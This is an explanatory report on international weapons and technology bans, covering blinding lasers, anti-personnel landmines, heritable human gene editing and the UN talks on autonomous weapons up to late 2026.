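The ICRC argued that blinding lasers were cruel. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 50 days, but soldiers blinded by lasers would not return. People get 80–90% of their sensory information through sight, and few countries have enough eye surgeons or rehabilitation services to cope with many people being blinded at once. Experts also thought that a silent, invisible weapon would be unusually frightening, even to the soldiers it missed.

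In 1988 Army lawyers rejected the legal argument, concluding that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser wouldn't cause unnecessary suffering and might be more humane than the alternatives. They took the same position in 1994, after the ICRC had published its evidence.

The Pentagon also had military reasons to give up the weapons. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995 without fully fielding one. Lasers need a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken them, and operators can't easily tell whether they have hit anyone. Most of this analysis comes from Human Rights Watch, which had an interest in finding the weapons useless, but Perry also found little enthusiasm for them among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

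Some officers evidently disagreed, since the Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. But an army without blinding lasers could still disable the same soldiers with rifles and artillery.

The Pentagon also had reason to fear blinding lasers in enemy hands, because its forces relied heavily on binoculars, gun sights and pilots. The ICRC warned that the lasers would eventually cost no more than an ordinary rifle, although the Army's model was priced at $85,000 or more. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons, argues that the prospect of enemies getting the lasers helped convince armies that they would be safer if nobody had them.

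The timing suggests that cruelty alone wasn't enough to get the weapons banned. The ICRC had published its medical evidence by 1993, but the United States still opposed any protocol in January 1995. In the next eight months the Chinese weapon went on sale, Congress took an interest, and the Pentagon reviewed what its own lasers were for. But cruelty does explain why anyone proposed a treaty instead of waiting for militaries to abandon an unpromising weapon. It also affected what governments said. Nearly every government that spoke publicly about its laser weapons denied that they were primarily meant to blind people permanently, which suggests that officials knew how the public would react.

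### Why may a laser burn but not blind?

In late 2014 the US Navy said a laser on the USS *Ponce* was ready for combat against aircraft and small boats. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, pointed out in Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* that the law would let the Navy burn enemy sailors to death with a laser but not use one designed to blind them.

The ICRC usually replied that blindness leaves people almost entirely dependent on others, whereas 60% of war casualties survive and recover fully. Dunlap found this insulting to blind people, many of whom work and live happily, and medically out of date. Both objections had some merit, although existing treatments are far from able to repair a badly burned retina.

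The comparison with death is also misleading, because most soldiers hit by ordinary weapons survive. By campaigners' figures, these weapons kill about 25 of every 100 soldiers they hit and permanently disable about 10, while about 60 recover completely. Replacing them all with lasers that blinded everyone they hit would save the lives of the 25 but permanently blind the 60 who would have recovered. Some people would still prefer that, but the choice is much harder than the one in Dunlap's title.

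Human Rights Watch doubted that armies would blind soldiers instead of killing them. It expected armies to blind soldiers first and then shoot them, particularly since an attacker couldn't see from a distance whether the laser had worked. At least as many people would then die, and more of the survivors would be blind.

This answers the claim that blinding lasers would be humane, but it doesn't prove that burning is any better. The general rule against unnecessary suffering applies to lethal lasers, as it does to shells and flamethrowers, and Dunlap thinks it is enough for blinding lasers too. But army lawyers had twice applied that rule to blinding lasers and approved them.

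### Has the laser ban held?

Protocol IV has about 110 parties, up from 99 in early 2011. They include China, Russia, Britain, France and the United States, which didn't join until 2009.

Human Rights Watch says the stigma from the ban helped ensure that no one has produced blinding lasers or used them in war. "Produced" must mean in quantity, because the group had counted at least five American prototypes in 1995. American forces took two types to the Gulf War but didn't use them. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser from the market after the ban.

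Whether soldiers had already used lasers to blind people is disputed. FAS's *Anti-Personnel Lasers*, a page on Iraqi weapons hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, reports more than 4,000 documented eye casualties from Iraqi lasers among Iranian soldiers in the 1980–88 war. The page says this number suggests that Iraq used some lasers deliberately to injure people. But it also says that tank-mounted rangefinders were the most likely cause, and that there is no confirmation that Iraq fielded lasers designed for use against people. American officials made similar accusations about Soviet forces in Afghanistan. According to Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters*, the CIA predicted "with high confidence" that the Soviet Union would later field weapons designed to blind.

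If the Iraqi figure is anywhere near right, lasers were blinding many soldiers years before the ban, and the rangefinders probably responsible would still be lawful. A doctor can recognize a laser burn on a retina but can't tell from it whether a gunner was measuring a distance or aiming at someone's face. The protocol has no inspectors to investigate. Austria proposed that members at least consult each other about problems, but the delegates dropped the idea, mainly for lack of time.

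Dazzlers raise the same problem of intent. A beam that dazzles someone at a few hundred metres can blind them at close range. American and British troops used dazzlers in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Vice's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons*. In Iraq, one American supply command recorded 12 accidents with green lasers in about five months. The accidents affected 14 of its own soldiers and left one blind in one eye (*GI Eyes Damaged by Lasers*, 2009). Under Article 4, that soldier wouldn't count as permanently blind if the other eye was healthy.

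The US Air Force paid scientists to study how lasers damage eyes in order to protect its own personnel. Drollette (2014) reports that some of the scientists admitted in 2000 that an army could easily use their findings to blind an enemy.

In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding the crew of one of its vessels with a military-grade laser. China replied that its sailors had only been measuring the Philippine vessel's distance and speed. Even if the Philippine account is correct, the injury was temporary and the two countries were not at war, so Protocol IV would be of little help.

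The ban has therefore probably stopped armies from buying weapons openly designed to blind, which was its supporters' main goal. It has been much less effective against lasers with another official purpose.

### Land mines: a ban on a weapon in wide use

Campaigners against land mines could point to many victims. Anti-personnel mines are cheap, last for decades and explode under whoever steps on them, often a farmer or a child. In the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan.

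In 1992, six organizations, including Human Rights Watch, started an international campaign to ban anti-personnel mines. The review conference that banned blinding lasers resumed its work on mines in 1996, and that May it agreed on limits rather than a ban. Armies could keep using anti-personnel mines if they fenced and guarded the minefields, or if the mines were built to destroy or deactivate themselves. The conference decided by consensus, so the major military powers could again veto the text.

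In October 1996 Canada invited governments that favored a ban on anti-personnel land mines to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Governments negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so a few opponents couldn't block it. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, among other changes, and didn't sign when the others refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan didn't sign either.

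Supporters of the laser ban had narrowed their text until the major powers could accept it, whereas supporters of the mine ban kept theirs broad, even though several of those powers would not join. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to use, develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear them. The 1996 rules had covered mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the new treaty dropped "primarily" so that a country couldn't claim that a mine had some other main purpose. Mines meant for vehicles remain lawful, as do devices that a soldier sets off by hand.

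Dunlap objects to this breadth in Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*. He argues that a ban on a particular weapon captures a "snapshot in time" of the technology, and that the treaty outlaws modern mines that switch themselves off as well as older mines that injure people decades later. An army that can't scatter the modern mines on an enemy runway may have to bomb it instead, leaving it useless for relief flights after the war. This is a real drawback, but an exemption for self-deactivating mines would have protected civilians only if the mines reliably switched themselves off. It would also have favoured countries that could afford such mines over poorer countries that were giving up their only mines.

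Altogether, 122 countries signed the treaty on December 3 and 4, 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. Membership eventually passed 160. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once produced mines have stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The treaty was not the only cause, since clearance, the end of several wars and the decline of the legal trade all contributed.

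Casualties have since risen again. At least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use and production. Many casualties come from unexploded shells or improvised mines laid by armed groups, which can't join the treaty. In South Sudan, children made up 90% of mine victims in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). At least 58 countries and territories are still contaminated (Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty*, 2026).

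### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland followed in January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on February 20, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines in enormous numbers in Ukraine. Russian minefields did a lot to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. In the 1990s supporters of the ban, including some retired generals, had argued that anti-personnel mines had little military value, and the war made this much harder to believe.

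Finland had never been entirely convinced by the mine ban. It had planned to defend its long land border with Russia partly with mines, so it didn't join the treaty until 2012, when Poland was the only other European Union country still outside it. Finland then destroyed about a million mines.

A member can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, a member since 2006, therefore couldn't withdraw during its war with Russia. In 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty until the war ended. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say that the treaty doesn't allow this. The rule keeps countries from abandoning the ban during a war, when they are most tempted to, but it also gives countries that expect a war a reason to leave before it starts.

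Five departures from a treaty with more than 160 members is a small number, but countries with no threatening neighbour give up little by staying. Norway is better evidence of the treaty's strength, because it also has a land border with Russia and has kept the ban.

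## 1990 to 2026: heritable changes to the human genome

Five countries left the mine ban after deciding they might need mines. Bans on making babies with altered genes have faced much less pressure, because nobody could make such babies for most of the time the bans have existed. Germany and Britain passed two of the earliest such bans in 1990. The only scientist known to have produced gene-edited babies did so in 2018 and went to prison.

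### Editing a patient, editing an embryo

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point. The most widely used tool is CRISPR. In its original version, a protein cuts the DNA and the cell repairs the break, ideally by copying a corrected sequence that scientists supply.

Regulators handle the editing of a patient's cells much as they handle any other new medicine. They review the laboratory evidence, allow trials, and approve the treatment if the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a baby boy in Philadelphia whose doctors rewrote a single letter of DNA in his liver cells with a treatment made just for him. Another patient, a 27-year-old man, died in 2022 of an immune reaction to the virus that carried the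 editing tool into his body. These therapies are designed not to alter sperm or eggs, so a mistake shouldn't pass to the patient's children.

If scientists edit an embryo while it is a single cell, every later cell should inherit the change, including the sperm or eggs of the future adult. This is much of the attraction, because a single injection in a laboratory dish could also free a family's descendants from a disease. One entrepreneur estimates that the injection might cost a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for patients often cost millions. However, descendants would also inherit any error.

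### How the law forbids it

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to alter the genes of human germline cells (eggs, sperm and the cells that give rise to them). Britain's law of the same year set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and listed a few things the regulator could never license.

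The main treaty is the Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim isn't to "introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". Because the rule depends on the aim, a doctor may give a cancer patient a drug that happens to damage sperm, but may not set out to change what the patient's children inherit. About 30 countries have joined. Britain stayed out partly because the convention was too strict about embryo research, and Germany partly because it was too lenient about research on people who can't consent.

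In 1998, a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the Council of Europe added to the convention a protocol that bans cloning human beings. Japan's *ヒトに関するクローン技術等の規制に関する法律* (Japanese Law Translation, 2000) forbids anyone to transfer a cloned embryo into the womb of a woman or an animal, and gives human dignity, people's safety and public order as the reasons. Several countries later also banned the transfer of edited embryos. Transfer is a convenient place to draw the line because it is a single act in a clinic, and research that stops short of it can continue.

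Britain's 1990 law defined an embryo as the product of fertilization, but cloning creates an embryo without fertilization. In November 2001 the High Court therefore ruled that the law didn't cover cloning, and Parliament passed a separate ban within three weeks. The country's highest court later decided that the 1990 law had always covered cloned embryos.

Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but the United Nations failed to agree on a treaty. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, and Britain and others refused. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34. The same dispute kept the US Congress from passing a federal ban.

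American law stops heritable editing indirectly. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must apply to the FDA, and may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, a clause in the annual budget has forbidden the FDA to spend money acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. Under the version Congress passed for 2026, such an application counts as "not received", so the 30 days never begin and a trial can't lawfully start. The FDA also can't assess the safety data or reject the application.

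The clause lasts only as long as the budget that contains it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The clause doesn't forbid privately funded laboratory research on embryos.

### Seventy-five countries

In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed the rules of 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. They considered laboratory research on edited embryos separately from using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

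| Policy | Laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 19 | 70 |
| Prohibited, with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
| Permitted | 11 | 0 |
| Unclear | 6 | 3 |
| No policy on this use | 56 | 18 |
| Total | 96 | 96 |

75 countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos, and none expressly permits them. The rules on laboratory research are much less clear, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

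The 75 bans vary in strength. The survey counted guidelines and professional codes as well as criminal laws, and many of the texts are older than CRISPR. In *Response to Levrier re*, a reply to a critic, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained that they had classified each country by the wording of its documents and hadn't tried to predict how courts or legislatures might use them. Darnovsky and Hasson work for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, but the survey's appendix quotes the relevant passages, so readers can check the classification.

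### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes his team had edited when they were embryos. The team had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. Another woman gave birth to a third edited child in 2019.

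The girls had little to gain from the edits. Clinics could already wash sperm so that a father with HIV doesn't pass on the virus. The edits also didn't match the natural variant that protects some people, and one twin seems to have kept a working copy of the gene, which would leave her open to infection.

Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui's team had forged its ethics approval. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. Health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade clinics to do what the team had done, but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors used the offence of practising medicine illegally, which lawmakers had written to punish unlicensed doctors.

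China closed this gap in 2021. Article 336 of its criminal code now covers implanting edited or cloned human embryos in people or animals, BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison. The court had convicted He Jiankui more than a year earlier under the existing law, although BioEdge calls the change retrospective legislation to justify jailing him. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

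In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium. They included two pioneers of CRISPR and Paul Berg, who had helped organize the Asilomar conference. Governments would promise not to allow any pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, judged the use medically and ethically justified, and had broad support at home. The director of the NIH backed the idea, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

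Other prominent scientists preferred to set strict standards for any first trial. Hardly anyone on either side wanted to start editing babies in 2019, so the disagreement was mostly about what should happen later. The moratorium would require a country to have broad public agreement as well as good data before going ahead, whereas under the alternative, researchers could expect to go ahead once they met the standards. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubted that either a moratorium or a treaty was practical and favoured an informed consensus that could adapt as the science changed.

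No moratorium treaty followed. In 2020 a commission of the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society described how a country might eventually approve a few uses of heritable genome editing. The first uses would prevent serious single-gene diseases in the children of couples who had little or no chance of producing a healthy embryo otherwise.

### What if it were safe?

Supposing that embryo editing became as safe as ordinary conception helps to sort the objections, because some would disappear and others wouldn't.

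Safety is still a serious problem. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place and occasionally causes the loss of a whole chromosome. Newer tools change DNA without cutting through both strands. One of them, prime editing, has reduced unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than one in 500 edits, though in ordinary body cells rather than embryos. Another, base editing, may make it possible to engineer embryos, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). A June 2026 news item listed by ISCT, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, reports that base editing has fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others.

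Even a very accurate tool may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If the edit failed in a random 10% of the cells and the clinic tests five, all five will look fine 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The 2020 commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that could confirm the edit in every cell. Some effects might also take decades to appear, or show up only in grandchildren.

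Better technology could in principle solve most of these problems, but few patients need heritable editing. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to fall ill, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all five have it is about one in a thousand, so a clinic can usually screen them and implant a healthy one. Screening is hopeless only in rare cases, such as when both parents have the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that there are fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The number is higher elsewhere. Perhaps 200 couples in India risk passing on a blood disorder called beta thalassemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa risk passing on sickle cell disease.

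Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises an embryo-editing company, would eventually like to help a larger group, such as older women who produce only a few embryos. But current methods edit embryos before anyone can tell which ones have the disease, so a clinic would have to edit the healthy ones too.

Some enthusiasts accept that the medical need is small and conclude that the real use is enhancement. Max Berry, a biotech entrepreneur, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that most of the people in the room wanted a smarter baby. Nobody knows how to make babies smarter reliably, since intelligence depends on a great many genes and on upbringing. But if they are right that the medical need is small, a narrow medical licence looks less stable, because a company that can treat only a dozen families a year has a strong incentive to seek a broader one.

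Making edits safe wouldn't settle the objections of principle, though it would weaken at least one of them. Critics say that future generations can't consent to an edit. Part of their concern is about experimenting on people who can't refuse, and that part would fade as the evidence improved. The lack of consent matters less when the edit removes a fatal disease, since nobody consents to their genes anyway and it is hard to imagine a child resenting the change. The objection is stronger for height or skin colour, where the child might well have chosen differently.

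Appeals to dignity don't depend on evidence in this way. The official commentary on the Oviedo Convention says the ultimate fear is the deliberate production of people, or whole groups, with chosen characteristics. A perfectly safe technique would make that fear more realistic. But people who value dignity don't all reach the same conclusion. Germany's national ethics council decided in 2019 that the human germline wasn't absolutely off limits, though it still called for a moratorium.

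If heritable editing became safe, it would also make inequality worse, because more rich families would buy advantages that their descendants would inherit. Public funding could help, though it wouldn't do much for people in poor countries. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that a parent who has suffered racism might feel obliged to change a future child's skin colour. Other critics ask what message people living with a disease would take from a programme to eliminate it.

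A moratorium until editing is safe makes sense if safety is the problem, but an objection of principle supports a permanent ban. It is often unclear which of the two a law is meant to be. The German government justified its 1990 ban mainly by the irreversible harm that failed experiments would do, so by that reasoning the ban should be open to review if editing becomes safe. The commentary on the Oviedo Convention gives less support for such a review.

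Public opinion is also mixed. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country favoured gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of them called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

### Britain's exception

British clinics may not implant an embryo whose DNA has been altered, and breaking this rule can mean ten years in prison. Researchers may edit embryos under licence but must not let them develop beyond 14 days. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* shows a Cambridge laboratory doing base editing in 2026.

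Parliament has made one exception to the rule for clinics, which concerns mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have their own DNA. It contains 37 genes, compared with about 20,000 in the nucleus, and children inherit it from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease, and some women have so many faulty mitochondria in their eggs that screening is unlikely to find a healthy embryo.

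In Newcastle's method of mitochondrial donation, embryologists fertilize the mother's egg and a donor's egg. They take the nuclear DNA out of both, then put the parents' DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets nearly all its genes from the parents and almost all its mitochondria from the donor. A girl born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable.

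In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to allow mitochondrial donation, but they didn't use it for seven years. During that time, an expert panel reviewed the science three times and the HFEA consulted the public. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48. The government denied that this was genetic modification, but it defined the term as changes to nuclear DNA. Critics reasonably thought that definition was convenient. Still, the boundary is easy to apply, because embryologists swap whole mitochondria without rewriting any genes and have no obvious way to use the technique to choose a child's height or looks.

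A clinic needs a specific licence to offer the treatment, and Newcastle received the first in 2017. An HFEA committee then considers each patient separately. It must be satisfied that her eggs are at particular risk of carrying the fault and that a child who inherited it would face a significant risk of serious disease. The HFEA also expects the clinic to show that screening is unsuitable or unlikely to work. By July 2025 it had approved treatment for 35 women.

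That month the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that eight children, including identical twins, had been born to seven of the 22 women treated. All eight were healthy at birth, though one later needed treatment for high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat. The level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was at least 95% lower in six of the babies than in their mothers' fertilized eggs, and 77–88% lower in the other two. All the children had levels well below those at which doctors usually expect disease.

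These results are encouraging, but they come from eight small children and can't show what happens in adulthood or in the next generation. The British Parliament allowed the technique even though the children's descendants can't consent, because the disease was grave, the women had no good way to have a healthy child of their own, and a regulator could check each case. Australia legalized the technique in 2022, starting with trials.

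The American budget clause blocks mitochondrial donation along with other heritable changes to the genome. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor, got around this by having the embryo transferred in Mexico. The baby boy was the first reported to be born from this kind of treatment for mitochondrial disease. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique.

### Ten more years?

In May 2025, three organizations that represent companies, scientists and doctors working on cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They cited the lack of evidence that it is safe, its small number of uses as other therapies improve, and the absence of ethical agreement (ISCT, 2025). Their members develop treatments for patients, so they have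 a commercial interest in avoiding a scandal over edited embryos, but independent scientific bodies have reached much the same view of the risks.

A ten-year moratorium fits these reasons poorly, because the organizations themselves think the safety research would take "much more than a decade", and nobody can set a date for an ethical consensus. The end date does at least force a review. Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the call in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, but they asked for a halt until strong ethical and legal rules are in place, which could take much longer.

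The organizations had companies in mind when they reaffirmed the moratorium in November 2025 (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). That summer the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had told NPR (2025) about plans for Manhattan Project, the first company to say publicly that it wanted to make gene-edited babies. The company closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Tie's co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, objected to a separate company of the same name in the Cayman Islands (WIRED, *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*). Tie immediately started another firm, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and follow the law. It hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026).

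A company can go abroad instead of waiting for American law to change. Preventive, whose investors include the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The Emirates is one of the five countries in the 2020 survey that have a ban with exceptions. Berry suggested at the Berkeley meeting that a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within two years.

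There is no obvious way to detect a secret attempt. The Chinese twins became publicly known because He Jiankui wanted them to. If a clinic corrected a disease gene to the version that most people have, a test of the child alone might show nothing unusual. Patent holders provide some protection. The Broad Institute, which licenses base and prime editing, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes, though universities and other non-profits don't need a written licence for internal research.

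Japan made the clearest change in the law in 2026. It had relied on guidelines, but in December 2025 an expert panel concluded that only legislation would make them effective. According to JST, the country's science and technology agency, the panel said that scientists couldn't yet assess the risks properly and that unexpected changes might pass to later generations. On July 17, 2026, parliament passed a ban on implanting edited embryos in people or animals. Violators face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must send the government a plan and wait 60 days, and the government can order them to change or suspend it.

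In the United States, the House of Representatives kept the embryo clause in its 2027 budget bill for the FDA, which it passed on June 4 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). Congress hadn't finished the budget by September, so it passed a stopgap, which President Trump signed early that month (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions. This one runs only until December 11, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*), when Congress will have to renew the clause again or let it lapse.

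## 2013 to 2026: autonomous weapons and the studies of why some bans succeed

Many of the countries that forbid gene-edited babies did so before anyone could make one. Since 2012 campaigners have asked governments to act just as early on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations for 13 years without adopting a binding rule. Most of the research on why some weapons bans succeed comes from the debate over whether governments could ever adopt such a rule.

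### Thirteen years of talks

In late 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. A coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, formed in April 2013. In May Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, recommended that countries suspend the testing, production and use of such weapons. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which governments had added the laser ban, agreed to discuss the subject. More than 80 countries attended the first meeting in May 2014, and about five of them called for a ban, according to *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015).

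Campaigners argued that a machine couldn't reliably tell civilians from soldiers or weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, and that courts might find nobody to punish for its mistakes. Many also thought it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill a person.

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, objected that autonomous weapons already existed. She defined an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and attack targets, using information it has gathered and constraints that people have programmed. South Korea reportedly had sentry guns that met this definition, Britain had missiles that selected their targets after launch, and China and Russia had sea mines that fired torpedoes without a human command. Because hardly anyone called these weapons illegal, Crootof concluded that autonomous weapons could not be illegal as a class.

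That is a good argument against the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. It is much weaker against a narrower ban, because systems that shoot down missiles over the open sea encounter few civilians, so their record is little evidence of how a machine hunting people in a town would perform. Even at sea, Crootof notes, the American Aegis air-defence system may have contributed to the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people.

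The talks moved slowly because the convention's members still decided everything by consensus. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016 and adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019. In 2021, Japan, the United States and others blocked progress towards binding rules, according to The Japan Times (2021). In 2023, members told the experts to draft "elements" of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, complained that this wording gave "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations".

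Support for a treaty grew anyway. In September 2025, 42 countries said the experts' draft was good enough to start negotiating from, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Meanwhile, the war in Ukraine gave armies a strong reason to want autonomy. Each side jams the radio links between drones and their operators, so engineers have written software that lets a drone finish its attack after losing contact. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, but armies haven't adopted them widely (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

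### Ban some, regulate the rest

The ICRC, which had pressed for the laser ban, has recommended since 2021 that states ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It wants a ban on those whose effects their users can't adequately predict and those that target people. It would allow others with limits on their targets, duration, area of operation and number of attacks, provided a person can intervene.

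The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers wording for a ban on targeting people. The ban would cover weapons designed or used so that they are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine, which is in effect a very crude autonomous weapon, in almost the same words.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also worries that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them.

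For everything else, the ICRC wants to limit targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. An army can lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying soldiers, but the bus may be full of ordinary passengers by the time an autonomous weapon finds it. A tank is much more likely to remain a lawful target.

This two-part approach would let navies keep their missile defences, which answers much of Crootof's objection to a complete ban. But compliance would be hard to check, because whether a drone looks for tanks or for people depends largely on its software, and an army could switch between the two with an update that outsiders could not see.

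Governments also disagree about whether new limits are needed. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for them. It said autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, and it wanted each country to decide how people should control the weapons. The United States also argued that autonomy could protect civilians. Both could be right about some uses, such as guiding a missile more precisely to a radar station. That would support permitting those uses, but it doesn't show that armies should be free to target people with autonomous weapons.

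### Geneva, November 2026

The experts agreed on their report on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, their chairman told the preparatory meeting. The report's definition excludes weapons for which a person chooses the specific target and the time of attack, such as a missile that a soldier fires at a particular tank. It calls for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, time and area, and a way to switch weapons off where feasible. The report also affirms that responsibility for an attack can't pass to a machine.

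According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained at the same meeting that a few governments had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. The ICRC pointed out that the final text did not ban machines from targeting people or ban unpredictable weapons, although a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support. The ICRC's criticism and the details of the experts' text come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference documents.

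In August the UN secretary-general and the ICRC president warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" (The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026)). They had first asked governments in 2023 to agree on binding rules by 2026. On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to urge members of the convention to start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

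Members of the convention brought different plans to the review conference that opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version due by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could apply such a document without waiting for ratification and revise it easily as technology changed.

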